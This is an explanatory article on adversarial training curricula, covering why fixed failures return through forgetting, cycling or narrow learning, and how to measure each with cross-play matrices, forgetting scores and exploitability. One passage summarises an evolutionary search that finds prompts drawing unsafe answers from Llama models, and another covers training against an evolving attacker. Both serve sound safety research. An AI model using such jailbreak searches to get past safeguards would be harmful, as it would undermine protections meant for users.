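# Forgetting and Cycling in Adversarial Training: Why Fixed Failures Return and How to Keep Them Fixed

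## Adversarial curricula and how fixed failures come back

An adversarial curriculum is a training sequence for an artificial agent in which a designer or an automatic process picks each new task or opponent because the agent does badly on it. The basic loop is to find something that defeats the agent, train the agent on it until it no longer defeats the agent, and search again. Researchers have run versions of this loop on maze solvers, simulated racing cars, programs that play Go and Dota 2, and language models that should refuse dangerous requests.

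The loop focuses training on current weaknesses. This makes it efficient but leaves old skills unpracticed, and people who run it long enough sometimes find that a failure they had fixed has returned, or seems to have.

Suppose a simulated robot has to cross a building. It first learns to get through a narrow door. The curriculum then moves on to rooms with a moving obstacle, and the robot learns to avoid that too. Later, it fails at a door again. This failure could have several quite different causes, and a fix for one may not work for the others.

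### The basic terms

Most work on adversarial curricula uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, such as "if the doorway is on the left, turn left". The *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting, say 1 for getting through the doorway and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

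A *level* is one particular environment, such as a room with a 60-centimetre door in its north wall. The *teacher* is the process that generates or selects levels, for instance a program that narrows the door whenever the robot gets through. Many teachers look for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own score:

regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

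Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, π* is the best policy for that level, and V is the expected total reward. If the best policy scores 1 at the door and the robot averages 0.3, the regret is 0.7. A door too narrow for any robot has a regret of 0, because the best possible score there is also 0. A teacher that maximises regret therefore has no incentive to build unsolvable levels, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, whereas a teacher that only looked for low scores could wall up the door.

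The best policy for a newly generated level is usually unknown, so the teacher estimates regret. One common estimate compares the highest score the agent has ever reached on the level with the score it now expects. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability, which favours levels the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. Under either criterion, a door that the robot passes every time scores close to zero, so the teacher has little reason to offer it again.

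The remaining terms come from games. *Self-play* means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both sides of the board. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. Against a goalkeeper who always dives left, the best response is to shoot right. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, if the shooter and goalkeeper each pick a side at random with equal odds, neither gains by switching to another strategy.

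### The loop in three settings

In unsupervised environment design, a teacher generates the levels on which an agent trains. Dennis and colleagues introduced this framework in 2020, together with a method named PAIRED. As described in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), PAIRED has a teacher and two learning agents, a protagonist (the agent that the designers care about) and an antagonist. In each round, the teacher builds a level. In the maze version, it places blocks one at a time, then the agent and the goal. Both agents attempt the level and update their policies to score better. The antagonist's score minus the protagonist's serves as an estimate of regret, and the teacher is updated to increase it. The teacher therefore gets the highest reward for a level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not.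 Once the protagonist catches up, the difference shrinks and the teacher has to find different levels.

The search does not need a trained teacher. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes a method that takes levels on which the agent recently had high regret, randomly adds or removes a few blocks, and keeps each edited level if its regret is also high. Its mazes start as empty rooms.

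In self-play, the opponent sets the difficulty. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which one side freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Each of these phases is one turn of the loop, with the frozen opponent replacing the level. Since the two sides improve together, the opponent stays at roughly the right strength without anyone designing a difficulty scale.

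In rounds of attack and defence, unlike in ordinary self-play, the two sides have different moves and different aims. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) gives an algorithm with one population of attack programs and one of defence programs. The algorithm selects, mutates and recombines the attackers, scores them against the current defenders, and replaces the worst attacker with the best if the best does better. The defenders then go through the same steps against the new attackers, and the two sides alternate for a set number of generations.

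Language models fit the same pattern. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2025) used an evolutionary search to find prompts that draw unsafe answers from models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and reports success rates above 90% on every model he tested. Fine-tuning on data from that search completed one round of the loop and made the models markedly safer without a loss of general ability. Samvelyan also applies the idea of regret to language models. Because a safe response exists for every prompt, the distance between the model's answer and that response can measure how badly the model fails on that prompt.

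There is a theoretical reason to hope that failures, once fixed, stay fixed. If an agent and a regret-maximising teacher reach a Nash equilibrium, the agent follows a *minimax regret* policy, meaning one that makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

minimise over π the maximum over θ of regret(π, θ)

If a single policy can solve every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does so, and our robot would no longer fail at any door. But Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems describe the equilibrium and do not guarantee that training reaches it. I think this is the theory's weakness for anyone worried about relapses, because relapses happen before equilibrium, and a real training run may never get there.

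### Three events that look like a returning failure

Suppose the engineers saved a copy of the robot, called a checkpoint, at each stage of training, and also kept the first door it failed on.

In the simplest case, the robot fails at that same door, with nothing else in the room, because it has forgotten what it learned about doors during weeks of dodging obstacles. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, describe forgetting as the loss of acquired traits that the agent later needs. It also matters here that a single policy could have kept both skills, since squeezing through a door doesn't conflict with stepping around an obstacle.

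Such training can cause forgetting, but doesn't always. *ASH* (2026) tested for it with an agent that learns to play long video games. The test put the agent's final checkpoint back at the start of Pokémon Emerald and compared it with the original learning run over 1.3 million steps, about six hours of play. Averaged over four runs, the final checkpoint reached the early milestones faster than the agent had while learning. But the game set the order of tasks, and no adversary steered training towards the agent's weaknesses, so the result is only weak evidence about adversarial curricula.

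Cycling needs an opponent that learns too. Let a second agent control the obstacle and park it just behind the door, on the left or the right, and let the robot commit to a side before it can see which. The robot goes left, so the opponent learns to block the left. The robot switches to the right and the failure looks fixed. The opponent moves to the right, the robot returns to the left, and the opponent follows it back. If the robot goes left with probability p and the opponent blocks the left with probability q, the robot gets through with probability

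p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

A robot that always goes left (p = 1) never gets through once the opponent settles on q = 1. A robot that picks at random (p = ½) gets through half the time whatever the opponent does. No fixed choice of side beats both placements, so each new best response can itself be beaten. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) describes the result as continual short-term progress with no overall long-term progress. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) associates this pattern with games such as rock-paper-scissors, the standard case, where strategies have no consistent ranking because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

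The old failure may also still be fixed while the robot fails on a new variant of it. For example, the robot passes the stored door every time, but the latest search has found a door set at an angle, and the robot jams in it. A log that records only "failed at door" makes this look like a relapse, but the robot has lost nothing and had simply learned something narrower than its engineers supposed.

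An agent trained against a single opponent can master that opponent and still lose badly to a new one. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports on an agent that trained only against one baseline opponent. Over 20 matches it beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but it lost by 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent that had trained with self-play. The experimenters had expected practice on randomised, imagined play to prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents, but the result contradicted this. No earlier failure returned in this experiment, so it is evidence of narrow learning rather than of forgetting.

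Some apparent relapses fit none of these cases because the agent never had the skill. When Mediratta and colleagues ran PAIRED on a car-racing task, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks after five million steps, although the antagonist found them easy. The teacher had exploited the protagonist early and then kept producing easy tracks that favoured the antagonist. Someone who looked only at the end of the run might mistake this failure for forgetting.

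### Telling the events apart

The natural check is to run the stored failure again. If the robot passes, the new failure is a variant. If it fails and an earlier checkpoint passed, the robot has either forgotten or is cycling. The rerun cannot distinguish between these, because a robot that has gone back to the left side of the door will also lose to the stored opponent that blocked the left. The robot has forgotten if a single policy could handle both the old case and the new one, and is cycling if none could. Training a fresh copy on both cases is a reasonable test, although the copy may also fail because its network is too small or its training too short.

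The answer can depend on what the agent can see. If the robot has a camera that shows the obstacle before it has to commit to a side, "go to whichever side is free" beats both placements. If it still keeps losing to old placements, the problem is forgetting, even though the game looks almost the same to an observer as it did without the camera.

Real results are often harder to classify. *PillagerBench* (2025) trained language-model agents through self-play in two Minecraft team games and tested them every five episodes against a set of built-in opponents. In one game, the agents' average points difference fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes. In the other, it improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15. The paper's explanation is that the opponent's strategy matters far more in the first game, so specialising against a copy of oneself does more harm there. The decline looks like forgetting, since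 earlier versions did better against the same opponents. But each test used only one episode per opponent, and a falling score doesn't show whether one policy could have done well against all of them.

Published work also tends not to distinguish forgetting from cycling. Samvelyan describes cyclic behaviour in which agents may forget how to play against their earlier selves, and *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports "cyclic catastrophic forgetting" in a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "strategy collapse" for an agent that forgets how to face a wide range of opponents, and cites work on cyclic strategies. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, however, lists cyclic dynamics and forgetting as separate faults. The looser usage is understandable because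 the two often occur together in self-play and some remedies help with both. For example, *BRExIt* (2022) credits training against all past policies with preventing both in Connect4, which it describes as a relatively simple game.

### Why the difference matters for the remedy

If the robot has forgotten how to handle the door, replay can fix this. The engineers put the stored door back into training alongside the obstacles. Because one policy can hold both skills, continued training can converge on a stable policy that has both. However, replay uses training time on old levels.

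Replaying the opponent that blocked the left does not solve the cycling problem, because it pushes the robot to the right, which the next opponent blocks. The robot needs a mixture of strategies, here an even chance of going either way. One way to get a mixture is *fictitious self-play*, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past strategies instead of the latest one. Jiang and colleagues note that replayed levels can count as past strategies of the teacher, so replay is related to fictitious self-play, and replaying a broad enough history can weaken a cycle. Even then, the robot may not learn to mix, because against an opponent that blocks each side half the time, "always left" scores as well as any other policy. A robot that settles on "always left" can be exploited as soon as the opponent notices.

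Another approach is to change the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues outline one such method, regularised Nash dynamics, which alters the rewards based on a set of earlier policies and then lets the players learn in the altered game until their policies converge.

More practice at the stored door won't help the robot with the angled one, because it already passes the stored door. The engineers could add the angled door to the archive and train on it, but the next search may find that the robot fails at a door with a raised sill. To generalise better, the robot has to train on doors of many widths, angles and positions. The search can help by looking for variety as well as difficulty. Samvelyan did this for TiZero, a football-playing system whose creators had described it as mastering the 11-a-side game. His search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and looked for damaging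 situations across all of them. It found substantial tactical weaknesses that ordinary matches could have left hidden.

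## Measuring forgetting and cycling

The success rate on the current training task, which people usually monitor, is a poor guide to progress in an adversarial curriculum because the task changes whenever the agent improves. In self-play against an exact copy, symmetry fixes the win rate at 50%, whether the agent still moves more or less at random, has become an expert, or has repeatedly cycled through the same few strategies.

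If foxes and rabbits both get faster, the foxes catch no more rabbits than before, and a graph of their catches stays flat. For this reason, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a sign of progress.

A teacher that generates levels hides relapses in another way. The robot from the previous section may still pass 60% of its training levels week after week when it has relapsed at plain doors, because the teacher stopped offering plain doors once the robot could pass them.

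Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against ancient ones) and global progress (against new ones). The training curve measures only local progress. They also report that earlier experiments in which competing populations evolved together had shown no long-term global progress. The populations usually cycled, abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Self-play in chess and Go has done much better, so the outcome depends heavily on the game.

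### Rerunning old failures

To measure historical progress, engineers save a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with its failure set, which contains the levels, opponents or attacks that defeated it. They store the exact settings of each level and a frozen copy of each opponent's network. They then test every later checkpoint on every earlier failure set, with learning switched off.

Some of each failure set should stay out of training. If the robot practises on all the stored doors, it may memorise them, and a low failure rate on them would then be weak evidence that it can handle other doors.

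The engineers should also rerun each new failure set on the checkpoint that produced it. The agent failed at every level in the set, but some of those failures were bad luck, so the same checkpoint will often fail less than 100% of the time on a second attempt.

Suppose that the robot fails on 90% of attempts when it tries its stored doors again. After training on doors, it fails on 5%. Two rounds later, after a lot of practice with moving obstacles, it fails on 40%. The forgetting score is

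forgetting score = failure rate now − lowest earlier failure rate since the fix

which gives 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points.

This adapts a measure from continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting of task j after training up to task k as

f(j, k) = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j)

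where a(l, j) is the accuracy on held-out examples of task j after training up to task l. In words, it is the best accuracy the system ever had on the task minus the accuracy it has now. Accuracy is one minus the failure rate, so the highest accuracy corresponds to the lowest failure rate.

An earlier measure used the accuracy just after the system had learned the task instead of the best accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues show the difference with a task on which accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Their measure gives 0.3, while the older one gives 0.2 because it leaves out the gain from 0.7 to 0.8 that was later lost.

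The score can be negative. If the robot's failure rate at doors falls from 5% to 2% during the obstacle rounds, its score is −3 points, which means practice with obstacles has made it better at doors.

A score of zero is harder to interpret, because an agent that never learned the skill has nothing to forget. In the car-racing experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, the protagonist that never learned simple round tracks would have scored near zero for forgetting on them. The raw failure rates should therefore appear next to the score. Chaudhry and colleagues measure failure to learn separately, as *intransigence*, the gap between the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data together and the accuracy of the system that learned the tasks in order. They find that reducing either forgetting or intransigence usually increases the other. A network kept close to its old state forgets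 less but also learns less.

### A baseline that misses relapses

The choice of baseline matters more than it may seem. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, who train a language model against an evolving attacker, define a forgetting statistic F. They take the attacks that succeeded at time t₀ and average the change in each attack's success rate since then:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀]

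The model counts as forgetful if F exceeds a chosen positive tolerance. If the robot's numbers were attack success rates, F would be 40 − 90 = −50 points. This would look like a large improvement, even though the model has lost 35 points of a defence it once had.

F compares the present with the time when the attack was found, before any fix. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time at t₀ can therefore add at most 10 points to F, even if the defence against it disappears completely. Moving t₀ to after the fix doesn't help, because the definition then selects a different set of attacks, those that succeeded on the later date.

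F is useful for checking whether the model is more vulnerable now than when the attack first appeared. It can be informative for attacks that rarely worked at first. If an attack succeeded 10% of the time when found, 2% after the fix and 40% now, F is 30 points and the forgetting score is 38. But an adversarial curriculum selects attacks that work well, and for those F can stay negative after almost any relapse.

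### Cross-play matrices

When the opponents also learn, one failure rate per stored set doesn't give enough information. A cross-play matrix has a row for each checkpoint of one side and a column for each checkpoint of the other, and each cell holds the win rate of the row's agent against the column's. If an agent trains against copies of itself, the rows and columns are the same checkpoints, and each diagonal cell is 50%.

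The table gives invented win rates for the sixth checkpoint of such an agent against the five before it. In the cycling case, the checkpoints play rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper and scissors in turn, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Opponent | Steady progress | Forgetting | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 95% | 30% | 0% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 90% | 35% | 100% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
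| Checkpoint 4 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |

In all three cases the newest agent beats its immediate predecessor, so beating the last version is reassuring but doesn't show which case applies.

Each column of the full matrix shows the results against one old opponent over the course of training. Under steady progress, the win rate against checkpoint 1 rises and stays high. With forgetting, it rises, perhaps to 90%, and later falls to 30%. With cycling, it goes 100%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 0% as the agent repeats its earlier strategies. Each row has the same pattern shifted by one place, so the matrix has diagonal stripes.

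*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* reports examples of cycling and forgetting in a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which the agent remembers the last three rounds. The experimenters saved 100 checkpoints from each training method. Under plain self-play, each checkpoint beat the one just before it and lost to the one just after, while wins and losses alternated between checkpoints further apart in training. An agent that trained against only the newer half of its history tended to beat opponents from that half and lose to slightly older ones.

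A third method trained new agents against a mixture of earlier ones. Checkpoints after the 37th lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and the losses grew as training went on. The paper describes this as forgetting. The matrix is evidence that the agents got weaker against those opponents, but it can't establish that one policy could have kept beating them while learning everything else, because the game is so close to rock-paper-scissors.

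### Cliff and Miller's plots

Cliff and Miller proposed playing agents against their opponents' ancestors in 1995, before deep learning. They studied simulated pursuers and evaders whose neural networks evolved against each other. Their plots show how the best individual from each generation on one side performs against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. Each result is a shaded cell, darker for a bigger win.

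Cliff and Miller expected steady progress to appear as smooth shading in the plot, since the oldest opponents should be the easiest to beat. They expected regular cycling to appear as diagonal bands. The plot covers about half of a full cross-play matrix because it leaves out matches against later opponents.

Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 plots from published work and found smooth progress in eight, no visible progress in four and regular bands in none. The other ten showed an irregular patchwork of rectangles and lines, which they call tartan. Some researchers had taken this pattern as evidence of cycling.

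Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. In the first version of the experiment, three numbers set each player's chances of choosing rock, paper or scissors, so small mutations changed play only slightly. The populations cycled about every 40 generations, and diagonal bands appeared in the plot. In the second version, each player was a small program that chose its next move from the opponent's last one. Mutations tended either to have no effect or to change play abruptly. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern.

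The third version used the same programs but gave every player an equal chance of reproducing, regardless of how well it played. These populations drifted at random without adapting to each other. The plot was again tartan, so a tartan plot alone is not evidence of cycling.

Cartlidge and Bullock told the two cases apart by recording what the players did. They marked every generation in which one population's best player mostly chose rock and every generation in which the other's mostly chose paper. In the cycling run, paper always followed rock, although on two of eight occasions paper appeared without rock. The drifting run had no such order. For the robot and the moving obstacle, the equivalent is to record which side the robot takes and which side the opponent blocks. A repeated sequence of "block left, go right, block right, go left" is much better evidence of a cycle than a mixed record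 of wins and losses.

### Why one rating cannot show a cycle

Many projects summarise progress with an Elo rating, the system used in chess. It gives each agent v a single number f(v) and predicts the chance that v beats w from the difference:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this model assumes a consistent order of strength. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and no three numbers can do this. The best available fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, when the real results are 100% or 0%.

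The result can be even more misleading if only neighbouring checkpoints play each other. Suppose each checkpoint beats the previous one 76% of the time, which is worth about 200 points on the usual chess rating scale. The rating then climbs by about 200 points per checkpoint for as long as training runs, even if the agent keeps cycling through the same three strategies.

Three checkpoints are enough to test for this. The test is to convert each win rate P to its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and add the values for A against B, B against C and C against A. If Elo's model holds, the sum is zero, because the rating differences cancel. If each of the three beats the next 90% of the time, the sum is about 6.6. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a broad class of symmetric two-player games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, splits into a part with a consistent order and a purely cyclic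 part. They add that few games are purely one or the other, so a rating usually captures only part of how players compare.

### Comparing populations

In a purely cyclic game, an improvement against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others, so Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that individual performance has no meaning there. They propose comparing populations instead, using a measure called *relative population performance*. Every agent in one population plays every agent in the other, and the win rates form a matrix, with ½ subtracted from each so that an even match scores 0. They then treat the matrix as a game in which each side picks an agent, possibly at random. The relative performance is the average score at this game's Nash equilibrium.

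For example, suppose one training run produces only a rock player and a paper player, while another produces rock, paper and scissors players. The first population does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest. The second does best by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors the rest. The second population then comes out ahead by 1/6, which corresponds to winning two games in three. Its advantage comes entirely from the scissors player, which the first population lacks.

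Adding an agent to a population can't lower the population's relative performance against any other population. Relative population performance is therefore a steadier measure than an individual rating, but it detects forgetting poorly because old agents that still have the lost skill stay in the population. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms* found that plain self-play, which cycled badly, did as well as or better than the other methods on this measure. This is probably because it ran through rock, paper and scissors early on, and those three are enough to build almost any strategy in the game. Balduzzi and colleagues saw something similar in Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide coins among several areas and the player who wins the most areas wins. The final self-play agent did worse than every other method they tried, but the collection of all agents from the self-play run slightly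 outperformed two of the three population methods. Someone who plans to deploy the newest agent should therefore evaluate it alone, without the older agents.

Equal relative performance can also hide a difference in skill. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two populations, each with its own rock, paper and scissors, that tie at equilibrium. The first population's paper beats rock almost every time, while the second's beats it only slightly more than half the time, so the first is much better at exploiting an opponent who always plays rock.

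Both measures depend on which agents are in the matrix. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would reasonably conclude that paper is stronger, and would find the cycle only after seeing scissors.

### Exploitability

A test against a new opponent, built for the purpose, partly gets round this. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy. When the robot goes left with probability p, the opponent's best response is to block the side the robot prefers, so the opponent wins with probability

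max(p, 1 − p)

An even mix has an exploitability of 50%, the lowest possible. A robot that goes left 70% of the time has 70%, and one that always goes left or always goes right has 100%. As the robot cycles between "always left" and "always right", its exploitability stays at 100%, while its success rate against the current opponent rises and falls.

In games too large to solve, engineers have to train the opponent, which makes the measure unreliable. If a trained attacker wins 30% of its games, the agent loses at least that often to some opponent, but a better attacker might win 80%. A low win rate for the attacker could mean that the agent is strong or that the search for an attacker wasn't thorough.

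### The joint-training test

The joint training mentioned in the previous section tests whether one policy could have kept both skills, which none of these measurements can show. A fresh copy of the agent practises a mix of the old and new cases from the start, with every opponent frozen. If the copy masters both, the original agent lost its skill through forgetting.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence against a reference model trained on the data from all tasks at once. They use this model to find out how well a task can be learned, and the same kind of model can establish whether one network can learn both of two tasks.

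After a joint run fails, engineers can do two control runs, one on the old cases alone and one on the new cases alone. If both succeed, the engineers can repeat the joint run with a larger network and more training. If the old and new cases still conflict, that is good evidence for cycling. The robot's choice between left and right is a conflict of this kind.

The joint run should include every opponent from one full turn of the suspected cycle. In a cycle of five strategies, one policy may beat two opponents and still lose to the others, so a joint run with only those two would make cycling look like forgetting.

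The agent in the joint run also needs the same observations as the original agent. In the ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, an agent that remembers recent rounds can recognise an opponent who always plays rock and switch to paper, or recognise one who always plays paper and switch to scissors. One policy can learn to beat both opponents, so an agent that loses this ability has forgotten how to do it.

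### How many games and how many runs

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms* used 30 games per cell. With a true win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error on 30 games is about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 60% is compatible with an even match. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 games per cell. At that rate, 100 checkpoints, which form 4,950 pairs, would need about 1.9 million games. Ten checkpoints form only 45 pairs, so it is usually better to save fewer checkpoints and play more games between them. In a large matrix, patterns that cover many neighbouring cells are more trustworthy than single cells, since a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of the 4,950 pairs by chance.

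For language models, a "game" is one sampled answer to an attack. The model may refuse an attack once and comply the next time, and Yu and colleagues warn that a single lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look harmless.

The forgetting score has its own bias, because it subtracts the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose the robot's true failure rate at doors stays at 10% and the engineers measure it with 30 attempts at each checkpoint. After ten checkpoints, the lowest measured rate will average about 3%, so the score will average about 7 points even though the robot has forgotten nothing. Retesting the best checkpoint on fresh attempts and using the new rate as the baseline removes most of this bias.

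More games can't replace more training runs. The 30 games per cell measure how one set of checkpoints plays, and another run from a different random start might not cycle. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms* shows matrices from a single run of each method because of the compute required, and readers have to trust its description of them as representative of many runs. Curves from several runs should appear separately, because two runs that cycle out of step, one winning while the other loses, average to a flat line that looks like stability.

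Search effort also has to be equal across checkpoints. If each attempt by an attacker has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts find a failure 18% of the time and a hundred attempts find one 87% of the time. A checkpoint tested with a hundred attempts will look far weaker than an identical one tested with ten. In training, Balduzzi and colleagues give every method the same number of calls to the procedure that finds best responses. Exploitability tests should likewise use the same attacker, number of attempts and training time for every checkpoint.

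## How training on new failures erases old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the robot practises with moving obstacles, each update changes weights that it also uses to get through doors. If the current training data includes no doors, the update is calculated without measuring its effect on that skill. How much the robot forgets depends on how the two tasks interact in the weights and on how long it goes without practising doors.

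### What a step on one level does to another

Let L_A(w) be the robot's loss on level A, a plain door, when its weights are w. The loss is the number that training tries to lower, and in reinforcement learning it falls as the expected reward rises. Let level B be a room with a moving obstacle. The gradient g_B lists how fast the loss on B rises as each weight increases, so a training step moves the weights a small distance the other way:

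new w = w − η g_B

where η is the step size. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point, gives the effect of this step on the door:

change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B)

The first term contains the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction and practice with obstacles also makes the robot better at doors; if it is negative, the robot gets worse at doors. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, one step of size 0.01 raises the door loss by 0.005.

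*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) measured these dot products in networks that learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks. Even when the networks also trained on stored examples, new examples on average interfered significantly with old ones. With a training method that favours agreement between gradients, new examples on average slightly helped with old ones.

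Once the robot has mastered the door, it has little left to improve, so g_A is close to zero and the first term almost disappears. That leaves the second term, which depends on H_A, the curvature of the door loss. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move away from their current values. If the curvature is 1 along a gradient of length 1, a step of size 0.01 raises the door loss by only 0.00005, a hundredth of the increase in the previous example.

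But the damage builds up if the steps keep going in the same direction. After n steps along a constant gradient of length 1, the weights have moved a distance of nη and the door loss has risen by

½ c (nη)²

where c is the curvature in that direction. With the same numbers, the rise is 0.005 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 100, so ten times as much training does a hundred times as much damage. This happens because the door's gradient is zero only at the starting point. As the weights drift, it grows and increasingly opposes the obstacle training. The hundredth step alone does 199 times as much damage as the first.

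A test that records only passes and failures may not show this decline for some time. If the robot used to clear the door frame by five centimetres and now clears it by one, it still passes every time. After a little more drift, it starts to hit the frame, and a long, gradual decline can look like a sudden relapse.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use the same approximation to put an upper limit on forgetting:

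forgetting ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

Here λ is the largest curvature of the old task's loss in any direction, and ‖Δw‖ is the total distance the weights have moved. A network should forget less if its old solution lies in a flat region or if the new task moves the weights less. The researchers tested this on images of digits with shuffled pixels, with and without training settings that favour flat regions. Forgetting of the first task was 19.4 when neither task used these settings and 1.6 when both did. Using them only for the first task gave 4.8 and only for the second gave 12.5, so in this experiment how the network learned the old skill mattered more than how it learned the new one.

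The approximation holds only near the old weights. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the upper limit is uninformative after large weight changes, although its experiments still found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting. The experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues were also limited to supervised learning, in which the training data come with correct answers.

Curvature explains only part of the forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) paired the same first task with 30 different second tasks. Only 12 of them caused forgetting by the paper's threshold, and the final loss on the first task ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. If the first task's curvature was the same each time, as the paper assumes, the differences in forgetting must come from how far and in which direction the second task moved the weights.

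Real gradients also shrink as the agent learns the new task. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes a network that learns task A and then task B. Early in the training on B, the network improves quickly with little harm to A. Later, the gains on B shrink while the interference with A accumulates. Eventually the combined loss on both tasks rises, even though the network is still improving on B. For the robot, this would mean that training for the last few points of success with obstacles could lower its success at doors by a larger amount.

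### Why a mastered level gets no practice

If doors kept appearing in the training data, their gradient would grow whenever the weights drifted away from the door solution, and it would pull the weights back. An adversarial curriculum removes this correction by dropping mastered levels.

The learnability score shows how quickly this happens. *No Regrets* (2024) defines it as

learnability = p(1 − p)

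where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and zero at 100%. If a teacher samples levels in proportion to their scores, a door that the robot passes 95% of the time gets about a fifth as much practice as a room it solves half the time.

Earlier work cited in *No Regrets* provides a good reason to use this score. In two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each training step. But this greedy rule accounts only for the next step, so it misses damage to mastered skills that is negligible over one step but becomes serious over a hundred.

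Stale scores make the problem worse. Suppose the teacher updates a level's score only when the robot plays that level. Once the door level's score reaches zero, the robot never plays that level again. The score stays at zero while the robot's real success rate falls to 70%, then 40%, then 0%.

With this score, new measurements help only if they are made before the robot has completely forgotten the door. If its success rate has fallen to 70%, learnability is back up to 0.21 and the door returns to training. If the rate has fallen to 0%, learnability is zero again, the same as for a door the robot has mastered. A regret-based teacher would still bring the door back, provided that it measured the door again, because a passable door that the robot always fails has a regret close to 1.

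Even if a mastered task stays in the training data, it may have little effect until the model begins to fail it. RLOO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms used to train language models, compare each answer with the average result of several attempts at the same question. If every attempt succeeds, no answer is better than average, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) shows that the question then contributes nothing to the update. With eight attempts and a 95% chance of success on each, this happens about 66% of the time.

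### Forgetting easy puzzles in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a goal square. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) used a curriculum to solve puzzles that specialised programs had failed to solve. One had 16 boxes, too many for an untrained network to reach a solution by chance and learn from it.

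They made easier versions by keeping the walls and choosing a random subset of the boxes and goals, starting with two of each. In each round, the system generated 500 boards, used the network to guide a search for solutions, and trained the network on the results. When the success rate hadn't improved for five rounds, the curriculum added a box. The network trained only on data from the current round, so it got no more practice on boards with fewer boxes.

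With the curriculum, the system solved the 16-box puzzle in 9.1 hours, while a specialised Sokoban solver and a general planning program both failed when given up to 24 hours. Skills also carried over to puzzles with more boxes, since the network trained on up to 13 boxes could already solve the full puzzle.

To test for forgetting, Feng and colleagues saved the network when it first reached 95% success at each number of boxes, from 2 to 16. They then tested every saved network on 500 random boards of every size. As training moved to harder boards with more boxes, success on easier boards with few boxes gradually fell.

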